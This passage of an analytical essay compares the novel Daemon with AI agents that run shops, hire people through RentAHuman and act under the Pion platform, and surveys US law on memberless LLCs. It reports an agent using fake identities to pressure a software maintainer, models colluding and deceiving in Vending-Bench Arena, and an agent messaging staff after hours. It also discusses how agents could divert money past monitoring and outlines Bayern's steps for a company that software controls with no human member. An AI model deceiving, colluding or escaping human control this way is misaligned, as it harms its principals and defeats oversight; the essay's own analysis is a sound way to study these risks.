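Petersson blames the ordering mistakes on the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. When an old order no longer fits in that window, the model has no trace of it and may order the same thing again. An ordinary stock program avoids this problem by keeping a count in a database and reordering when the count gets low. Sobol's program also works from records, so it would have had an exact count of its gloves, but it couldn't have talked to the barista about the eggs.

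PC Gamer reports that Mona also often messaged the baristas outside their working hours. An agent doesn't get tired or go home, so it needs a rule against messaging staff after hours.

Experiments like this can also burden outsiders. The baristas chose to work for an AI, and Andon Labs pays them. A baker who has to sort out a muddled order, or an official who has to read a bad application, hasn't agreed to take part and isn't compensated for the extra work.

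By mid-May, the café had taken in more than $5,700, or about $190 a day, and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista Mona hired, told AP that workers like him were pretty much safe and that "the middle bosses" should worry.

### Can agents earn money at all?

AI systems can run businesses in some circumstances. Andon Labs started with Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. In late 2024, every model failed at it. *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises*, a French report, describes how the best of them wrote to the FBI about a financial cybercrime in progress after wrongly concluding that someone had broken into its bank account. By May 2025, a newer model, Claude Opus 4, was outperforming the human used for comparison, and by the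 end of that year the best models were running a real vending machine at Anthropic for a profit.

Vending machines are much easier to run than shops because they have little or no rent, no staff and a few products that people already want. Andon Market has to sell enough candles to cover $7,500 in monthly rent before it makes a profit. A human shopkeeper might fail there too, and without a similar human-run shop for comparison, it's hard to say how much of the loss comes from the AI.

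In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models come up with their own businesses and compete to make the largest real profit. One business offers same-day funeral programs, and others are called Santa Picked Up and Tacky & Bright. Eight of the listed businesses had made 11 sales in total and lost $1,142, including $503 lost by the funeral program business.

So far, agents can set up a business but have trouble finding customers. An agent with money can open a website, write to suppliers and hire a clerk, but an honest one also has to persuade people to buy its product. The Daemon avoids this problem by taking a share of the revenue of companies that already have customers.

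The losses are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Andon Labs says both its shop and its café have improved with each new model, and it expects them to become profitable. An agent with a rich backer can keep hiring people even if it loses money, as Sobol's program does at the start with his borrowed money.

### Pion

On 14 September 2026, Andon Labs opened Pion, the software behind its shops, to other people. The company describes it as a research preview and has a waiting list. Users hand over a business, or an idea for one, to agents that have email, a phone line, a browser and access to a bank account.

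According to *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), a Russian news report, the user sets the general direction and can step in at any level. A supervising agent called Andonos gives tasks to the other agents, checks that they stay on course and keeps the user informed. Andon Labs had used Pion in its own projects for more than a year and is offering some teams grants to test it. The company admits that the agents still make mistakes and that the businesses running on Pion are losing money.

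It says it does this because the public, AI researchers and policymakers should know how far AI systems can acquire resources on their own by running businesses. According to technews (2026), in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, a business that runs itself might make goods cheaper if people supervise the agent and it shares their aims, but an agent with different aims could spend what it earns on something else. Karnofsky's AI copies, for example, do this when they begin to divert their companies' money.

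Andon Labs' founders also wrote that such businesses are coming anyway and that they would "rather be the ones running it first", while watching every interaction. This is a good argument for one shop in Cow Hollow, where Stamm can look into anything odd, but a weaker one for a product with many users.

If each business had one serious problem a month and automatic monitoring caught 95 percent of them, Andon Labs would miss about one problem every seven months with three businesses and 50 a month with 1,000. The company recognizes the risk of running many unsupervised businesses and says automated monitoring is its highest priority. The Japanese writer at technews still finds a "dangerous optimism" in its account, because Andon Labs tells the early failures as funny stories and trusts better models to fix them. Better models might avoid mistakes such as ordering the wrong amount of bread,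 but they might also be better at hiding a payment.

### A website for renting people

AI agents can hire people through RentAHuman, a site that software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder, Patricia Tani, launched in February 2026. The jobs include making deliveries and checking things in person. The site's homepage includes the line "AI needs your body", according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (2026).

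JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes how a hire works:

1. A company or developer connects an agent to the site.
2. The agent searches the profiles by skill, place and price, or posts a task for people to apply for.
3. A person does the work.
4. The agent pays.

On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, Liteplo says he is turning humans into API endpoints. An API endpoint is an address where one program sends a request and gets back a result, such as today's exchange rate. The comparison fits the Daemon's task loop very well, except that people can change their minds or take breaks.

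Futurism's *Boss Moves* reported that the site claimed more than 470,000 people for hire in its first weeks. Liteplo claimed 500,000 users within two weeks of the launch, and by July the figure was over 776,000. All of these numbers come from the company. They count sign-ups, meaning people who filled in a form, including JURIST's commentator, who joined mostly out of curiosity.

There is much less evidence of finished work. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human*, written when the site had thousands of people and roughly 70 connected agents, found a $40 job to collect a package in San Francisco. Thirty people had applied, but two days later nobody had done it. The job that the site promoted most, holding up an advertising sign, was a contest that would pay only three of the people who did the work. Gadget Review could verify only one success, in which Pierre Vannier, who runs an AI startup, was paid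 to check some passwords that programs use.

Liteplo also claimed $20,000 in monthly revenue, or 4 cents per user. If the site made all of it by keeping a tenth of each payment, workers would have earned $200,000 a month in total, an average of 40 cents each. If some of it came from subscriptions, they would have earned less.

Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, offered himself for hire to AI agents on RentAHuman for two days, but none booked him and he earned nothing. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reprints the start of his article. Futurism gives his rate as $20 an hour, well below the site's default of $50, while The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* gives it as $5. He probably lowered it when no bookings came.

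Rogers then applied for jobs. One offered $10 for listening to a podcast and posting about it, but he never heard back. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to take flowers and some marketing material to Anthropic. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him. He finally took a job putting up flyers but didn't get paid for that either.

The flower delivery was an advertisement for an AI startup. Adi may have chosen Rogers and written the ten messages, but the startup wanted the flowers delivered for the publicity. This seems to be normal on the site, since most agents there work for whoever connected them. The tasks may not even come from agents. Wilkins found in *Jobless Men Keep Going* that people looking for work had flooded the board where agents were supposed to post jobs.

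The shortage of work makes secret recruitment less of a worry for now. But the slow part is already done, because hundreds of thousands of people have signed up on the site and agreed in advance to take orders from software. In the novels, Sobol had to build online games to find such people.

### Pressure without pay

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described an agent that used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. A maintainer decides which changes go into a program that other people use, and is often an unpaid volunteer. Several strangers who appear to agree on a change are harder to ignore than one.

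Human attackers seem to have used the same trick on the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a compression program used on many computers. Several accounts, probably fake, complained that he was too slow and should accept help. He did, and his new helper later hid a backdoor in the program. An engineer discovered the backdoor in 2024.

An agent could use this kind of pressure without a company card or a backer, and if it failed, it could try other maintainers. If each maintainer had an independent 2 percent chance of giving in, an agent that approached 100 of them would have about an 87 percent chance of succeeding with at least one. Maintainers talk to each other, however, and a warning from the first few would reduce those odds.

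The fake identities aren't evidence of the agent's ultimate goal, because they could be just as useful for a job somebody gave it as for a plan of its own.

### Did any of them want the money for themselves?

It is hard to tell from outside whether an agent is saving money for its owner or for a secret purpose, because it will behave the same way until it spends the money. Andon Labs can see Luna's account, and screens in the shop show its sales to the dollar, so a large unexplained payment would stand out. None of the reports on Andon Market or the café mentions one, and although the gloves were a waste of money, they went to the café.

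The simulations have produced more worrying behavior. In Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents compete, Andon Labs found that Claude models, starting with Opus 4.6, colluded and deceived. Anthropic took this into account when training Opus 4.8, which deceived less. The agents were pursuing their assigned goal of making a profit. A person who hires such an agent could end up responsible for price-fixing even if the agent has no goal beyond the one it was given.

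Agents can also serve the people they act for badly without anyone noticing. In April 2026, Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell things for 69 of its employees with real money and no human intervention. The agents made 186 deals, worth about $4,000 in all. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, and some agents performed much better than others, but the people taking part couldn't tell. A business owner whose agent negotiates with suppliers or sets wages could also lose money this way without finding out.

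One of the agents in that market also spent its own money on 19 ping-pong balls, which seems to be the closest any of these systems has come to acquiring something for itself.

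## What stands in the way of a business that no person controls?

The agents that hired people in 2026 had companies to vouch for them. Andon Labs signed Luna's lease and formally employed its staff, and most agents on RentAHuman work for whoever connected them. A business with nobody behind it would have to deal with banks, landlords and tax offices by itself, and most of them ask for a person's name.

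### Where a business has to name somebody

Most of the legal writing on this subject is about the United States, where a new business usually needs five things:

- **Registration.** The owners of a limited liability company, or LLC, are called members, and they aren't normally responsible for its debts. To create one, somebody files its name, its address and the name of an agent who will accept legal papers.
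- **A bank account.** Banks have to verify who their customers are. For a company, this normally includes at least one person who controls it.
- **Contracts.** Software can't be a party to a contract, so the other side needs a person or a company that it can sue.
- **Tax filings.** Before it issues a tax number, the Internal Revenue Service asks for a named individual who is responsible for the company.
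- **An employer of record.** Somebody has to check new workers' documents, withhold their taxes and, in most states, insure them against injury.

Registration is the smallest obstacle. Most states sell what the law professor Lynn LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, calls anonymous entities. The states don't ask who controls these companies, so they can't tell the police. When LoPucki wrote, a bill to make companies name the people in control had been before Congress for nine years, and LoPucki reported that it had little chance of passing. Congress passed a version in 2021, the Corporate Transparency Act, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

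That leaves the bank to do most of the checking. It compares a customer's name with identity documents and sanctions lists, and later watches for payments that don't fit the customer's business. These checks can show that a person exists and has agreed to answer for an account, but not that they make the decisions, because they may be a frontman who lends their name to somebody else.

Company directors are supposed to use their own judgment, but LoPucki describes a trade in "nominee" directors, some of whom agree to do whatever they are told. Two of them were each listed as directors of more than 4,000 companies. Spending one hour a year on each company would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

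Still, a frontman is a serious weakness for software that wants to stay in control, because the law gives him the power. He can empty the account, resign or talk to the police. Suppose a program uses ten companies, each with its own frontman, and each man has a 5 percent chance of letting it down in any year. The chance that all ten are still loyal after ten years is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6 percent. A program that wanted to last would be much safer if it didn't need anyone's name.

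### Bayern's company without members

In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that replaces its workers with machines, lets computers make its decisions and buys back all its own shares, so that nobody owns it. According to JURIST, he concluded that outsiders would hardly notice the change.

The law professor Shawn Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that American law had since made such a company surprisingly easy to create. He set out the method in four steps in a later essay, *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019):

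1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement, the private contract that governs it. The agreement says that the company will do what a particular program decides.
3. The founder gives the company the computers and software rights that the program needs.
4. The founder leaves, and the company has no members.

The program is still only property, but the company is a legal person, so it can own a house, sign a contract or sue somebody, and the program controls when it does. The program can be as simple as one of Bayern's examples, a service that finds online storage for customers.

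Normally the company wouldn't last long. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model act under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern points out that this rule isn't on the act's list of rules that an operating agreement can't change, so the founder could remove it in step 2. New York allows 180 days "or such other period as is provided for" in the agreement, as Bayern (2019) notes in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*.

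In the 2014 essay, Bayern gives the example of software that runs a network of vending machines. It pays people in Bitcoin to install and fill the machines after verifying that they have done the work. This closely resembles the Daemon's task loop. Bitcoin matters to the example because software can hold and send it without a bank. But the people who fill the machines and the landlords whose buildings they stand in would have to accept it.

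Bayern offers two alternatives in case a court insists that every company must have members. A founder could create two companies, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. Or the company could have members who can't control it. He imagines 1,000 strangers, each paid a small sum to join, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any change. If twenty have promised to vote no, no change can ever pass.

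### Would a court accept it?

Bayern's main critic is the lawyer Matthew Scherer. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), he points out that New York's law defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons". He reads this to mean that a company stops being an LLC when it loses its last member, and that the period without members is only a short gap in which to find a new one. He also notes that the law refers to a manager as "him or her", which suggests that its drafters had people in mind.

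Bayern replies that a definition can't override a rule elsewhere in the same law that plainly lets a company exist without members for a while. Virginia lets people create LLCs with no members at the start, so that lawyers can keep them ready for future clients. Companies have also managed other companies for decades, in New York as elsewhere, and nobody thinks the words "him or her" forbid it.

I think Bayern wins the argument about definitions, but Scherer also thinks that a company run only by software is so far from what lawmakers intended that a court would call the result absurd.

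Bayern uses a hypothetical case to show how hard it would be for a court to act on this. A robot's company buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors find out and sue. Bayern asks what a judge could sensibly do, since it would be unfair to return the house to the seller, who has already been paid.

A judge would do better to appoint somebody to sell the house, pay the company's debts and decide who should get the rest, as courts do when ordinary companies close. Bayern is more convincing when he asks how the case would get to court. Operating agreements are private, so the neighbors might never find out, and it isn't clear what wrong they could say the company had done to them.

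LoPucki doubts Bayern's reading of both laws but accepts that the pair of companies would work. Only one state would need to allow this, because American courts generally decide questions about who runs a company under the law of the state where it was formed. Bayern, Burri and colleagues have looked for similar possibilities in German, Swiss and British law.

A company without members would still have to obey the law. Bayern says the state could regulate it, anyone it harmed could sue it, and a court could dissolve it. If it ignored a lawsuit, it would lose. Something like this happened in 2023 to Ooki DAO, an online trading organization that its users ran by voting through software. Nobody came to court to defend it, and a federal judge in California ordered it to pay about $644,000 and shut down.

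### Why LoPucki thinks such companies would be dangerous

LoPucki calls a company that software controls without any human participation an algorithmic entity. He thinks a dangerous program would become much more dangerous if it had a company, because the company would give it an identity. A program that locks people's files and demands a ransom can collect the money in Bitcoin, but can't easily use it to rent a building or open a bank account. A false human identity could fail at any time, and somebody would eventually want to meet the person. Nobody expects to meet a company, and it can send a different employee to each meeting.

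Bayern sees little extra risk, because a program can already do all of this with one willing human partner. LoPucki gives three reasons why a program without a partner would be worse:

- It might do things that almost any person would refuse to do.
- The government couldn't threaten anyone with prison, and no friends or relatives could shame the program into stopping.
- It could copy itself into new companies, each of which takes as little as an hour and can cost as little as $70 to form.

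LoPucki argues that copying is also a way to escape regulation. He supposes that ten governments are considering a ban on algorithmic entities, and that each is 90 percent likely to pass it. If an entity had a copy in all ten places, one copy would survive on average. But there is about a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) that all ten bans pass and no copy survives, and that chance would be higher if governments imitated each other, as they often do after a disaster.

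He also doubts that governments would try very hard, because they compete to sell company registrations. In 2004 these sales brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue. A small state that banned algorithmic entities might lose customers who have nothing to do with AI but don't want to answer questions.

LoPucki expects people to create these companies for many reasons, one of which fits Matthew Sobol. He writes that people might trust software to spend their money after they die, on purposes that inheritance law wouldn't allow or on making themselves more important in history. He also says that science fiction has never seriously tried to explain how an artificial intelligence would gain control, though Suarez had by then published two novels that try to.

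### The law in 2026

State lawmakers have mostly responded by declaring that AI isn't a person. Idaho passed such a law in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) reports that Representative Cody Maynard filed House Bill 3546 in Oklahoma that January. He said AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and he wanted to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents.

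Ohio's House Bill 469 would prohibit AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*. It would also make users, and in some circumstances developers and manufacturers, liable for the harm their systems cause. The bill's sponsor, Representative Thad Claggett, wants courts to blame a human and not "some machine that somebody hid behind" (Route Fifty, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025).

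Claggett introduced his bill on 23 September 2025, and a House committee heard testimony on it in October and November, according to FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* (2025). The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page showed the bill still in committee in April 2026.

A law that only denies personhood to AI would do little to stop Bayern's company, since he never claims that the program is a person. The legal person is the company, which owns the house. Ohio's ban on AI leaders comes closer to stopping it, but a judge would have to decide when software is leading a company, and many firms already let programs set prices or calculate pay. The ban also might not apply to a company that was formed in another state and only does business in Ohio.

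In 2018, Vermont passed a law that lets an LLC use a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers, for its governance "in whole or in part". Wyoming followed in 2021 with rules for companies whose members make decisions through blockchain software. Both laws are written for companies with members, so they don't settle the argument between Bayern and Scherer.

The law is also unclear about when a program's promises bind anyone. Scholz (2018) says that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most states adopted about twenty years earlier for simple automation, could make every contract formed by an algorithm valid merely because it is electronic. She thinks this would invite fraud and suggests borrowing from agency law, which determines when an employee or other representative can bind an employer to an agreement.

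The court decisions so far concern simpler programs than Luna. In 2020 Singapore's highest court enforced trades between two programs even though a fault had set the price at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had knowingly taken advantage of the mistake, the court considered what that side's programmer knew when he wrote the program. This test would be much harder to apply to a language model, because nobody writes its decisions in advance.

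In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a customer about 800 Canadian dollars because its website's chatbot had given him wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The same reasoning would probably apply to a company whose agent promises somebody a job, but it wouldn't help a customer of a business run by software if there were no company to hold responsible.

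### Who answers to the worker?

The agents on RentAHuman can't be sued either. A robot is property, as Michalski (2018) explains in *How to Sue a Robot*, and so is a program. If an agent offers a woman $100 to photograph a building and never pays her, JURIST's commentator thinks she might be able to sue the developer who built the agent, the company whose account it used, or the website. He complains that the site avoids the question of who is liable by saying that agents "hire" people.

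The company with the account is the most natural one to hold responsible, since it started the agent and would have paid the $100. It is harder for the worker to find out which company that is, and a lawsuit over $100 is rarely worth the trouble. The website could solve this by holding the money before the work starts and naming the customer in a dispute.

If she falls and breaks her leg on the way, in most American states she can claim on the employer's insurance without proving that anyone was careless, provided she is an employee. An independent contractor usually has to prove that somebody else was at fault.

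Courts haven't agreed on how to classify people who work through apps. JURIST reports that Britain's Supreme Court gave Uber drivers the right to a minimum wage in 2021, largely because Uber closely controlled their work, but that an Amsterdam court ruled the other way on similar drivers in January 2026. The JURIST commentator thinks agents could strengthen the workers' case. A court is more likely to find employment where the worker has little freedom, and a machine that can't make exceptions gives more exact instructions than most bosses do. This wouldn't help people hired for a single errand, which still looks very different from a job.

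A worker injured at a company with no members could also have trouble collecting damages. If its software keeps $2,000 in the account and spends the rest, and her hospital bill is $80,000, she could win her case and still be $78,000 short. Bayern answers that forming an LLC doesn't protect people from responsibility for their own carelessness, so she might sue the designer for releasing something dangerous. He also suggests that states could license such companies on condition that they pay a yearly fee, accept legal papers electronically and pay any damages a court awards. Compulsory insurance would protect her better, since an insurer would want to know who was running the company before selling it a policy.

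Responsibility is hardest to establish when the work is illegal. JURIST's commentator imagines a stalker who tells an agent to learn everything about somebody's daily routine. The agent asks one worker when the target leaves a building, another to photograph an address, and a third to note which car is parked outside. None of the workers knows they are helping a stalker. They are like the people in *Daemon* who carry one part of a weapon across a city, except that the person who gave the original instruction is alive, and the police could arrest him if they found him.

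The commentator also worries about a case in which nobody asked for anything illegal. An agent with a broad but lawful goal might come up with an unlawful errand that its owner never saw and couldn't have predicted. A criminal conviction would then be difficult, because most serious crimes require intent or at least recklessness. A civil case would be easier, since courts usually ask whether the owner should have foreseen that general kind of harm, not the exact instruction. An owner who lets an agent hire strangers and never checks what it asks them to do should expect some kind of trouble.

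Identity checks on payments don't solve this, because they verify who people are without examining the errands. RentAHuman pays through ordinary cards and bank transfers. When the commentator signed up from Iran, it told him, before he had applied for any, that paid tasks weren't available in his country. The same system could pay all three of the stalker's helpers if they lived in a country where paid work was available.

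### How the Daemon avoids the problem

The Daemon rarely needs to open an account or register a company, because it takes over firms that already exist. Their directors are real people who passed the bank's identity checks years ago. Each firm already has a tax number, a payroll and a lease, and everyone who signs for it really does hold the job they claim. The executives become frontmen for the Daemon without choosing to, and the threat to erase their data gives them a strong reason to stay quiet.

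Most of the safeguards were designed to catch a false or missing owner, so they work quite differently on a captured company:

| Safeguard | New company left to software | Company captured by the Daemon |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's identity check | Stops it, unless a person signs | Finds only genuine customers |
| Public list of owners | Has nobody to name, or names a frontman | Correctly names the shareholders |
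| Ban on AI managers | Applies if somebody finds out | Applies, but the witnesses are afraid to speak |
| Audits and tax inspections | May find that nobody is in charge | May find the payments to the Daemon |
| Workers' right to sue | Worth only what the company owns | Works normally, at the shareholders' expense |
| Order to dissolve the company | Ends the business | Ruins the victim and leaves thousands of others |

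Employment law would protect the staff well. A machinist who loses a finger at a factory the Daemon has taken over can claim on its insurance, as he could before Sobol died. Refusing to pay such claims would hurt the Daemon's operation by attracting lawyers and inspectors. Mosely and the other operatives have no such protection, since no company admits to employing them.

Banks would also remain a threat to the Daemon. A court can order them to freeze an account, so an investigator who spotted the tribute in their records could stop the payments without touching the Daemon's software. But the Daemon captures financial companies too, so some banks might not cooperate.

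Making users or developers liable, as Ohio proposes, would achieve much less. Sobol is dead, and his money is abroad. A court would be unlikely to call an executive a user of the program that is blackmailing him. CyberStorm's programmers wrote parts of the program without knowing what they were for. LoPucki's point about deterrence applies here because the law has nobody left to deter.

The Daemon faces the ordinary checks when it sets up a company of its own, such as Daedalus Research, Inc., which employs Anderson. Bayern thought a corporation couldn't exist without people in charge, because the law requires a board of human directors. LoPucki tested this by registering a Delaware corporation whose charter has an LLC manage it instead of a board, and the state accepted it. Daedalus could therefore exist on paper with no people in charge, but somebody still had to open the account that pays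 Anderson's salary, and that person could tell the police about it.

By the second novel, many of the Daemon's followers pay each other in darknet credits, which no bank handles. A farmer near Greeley can buy a pump part without anyone checking his documents. But he still needs dollars for his property tax, and the county knows who he is and where his farm is.
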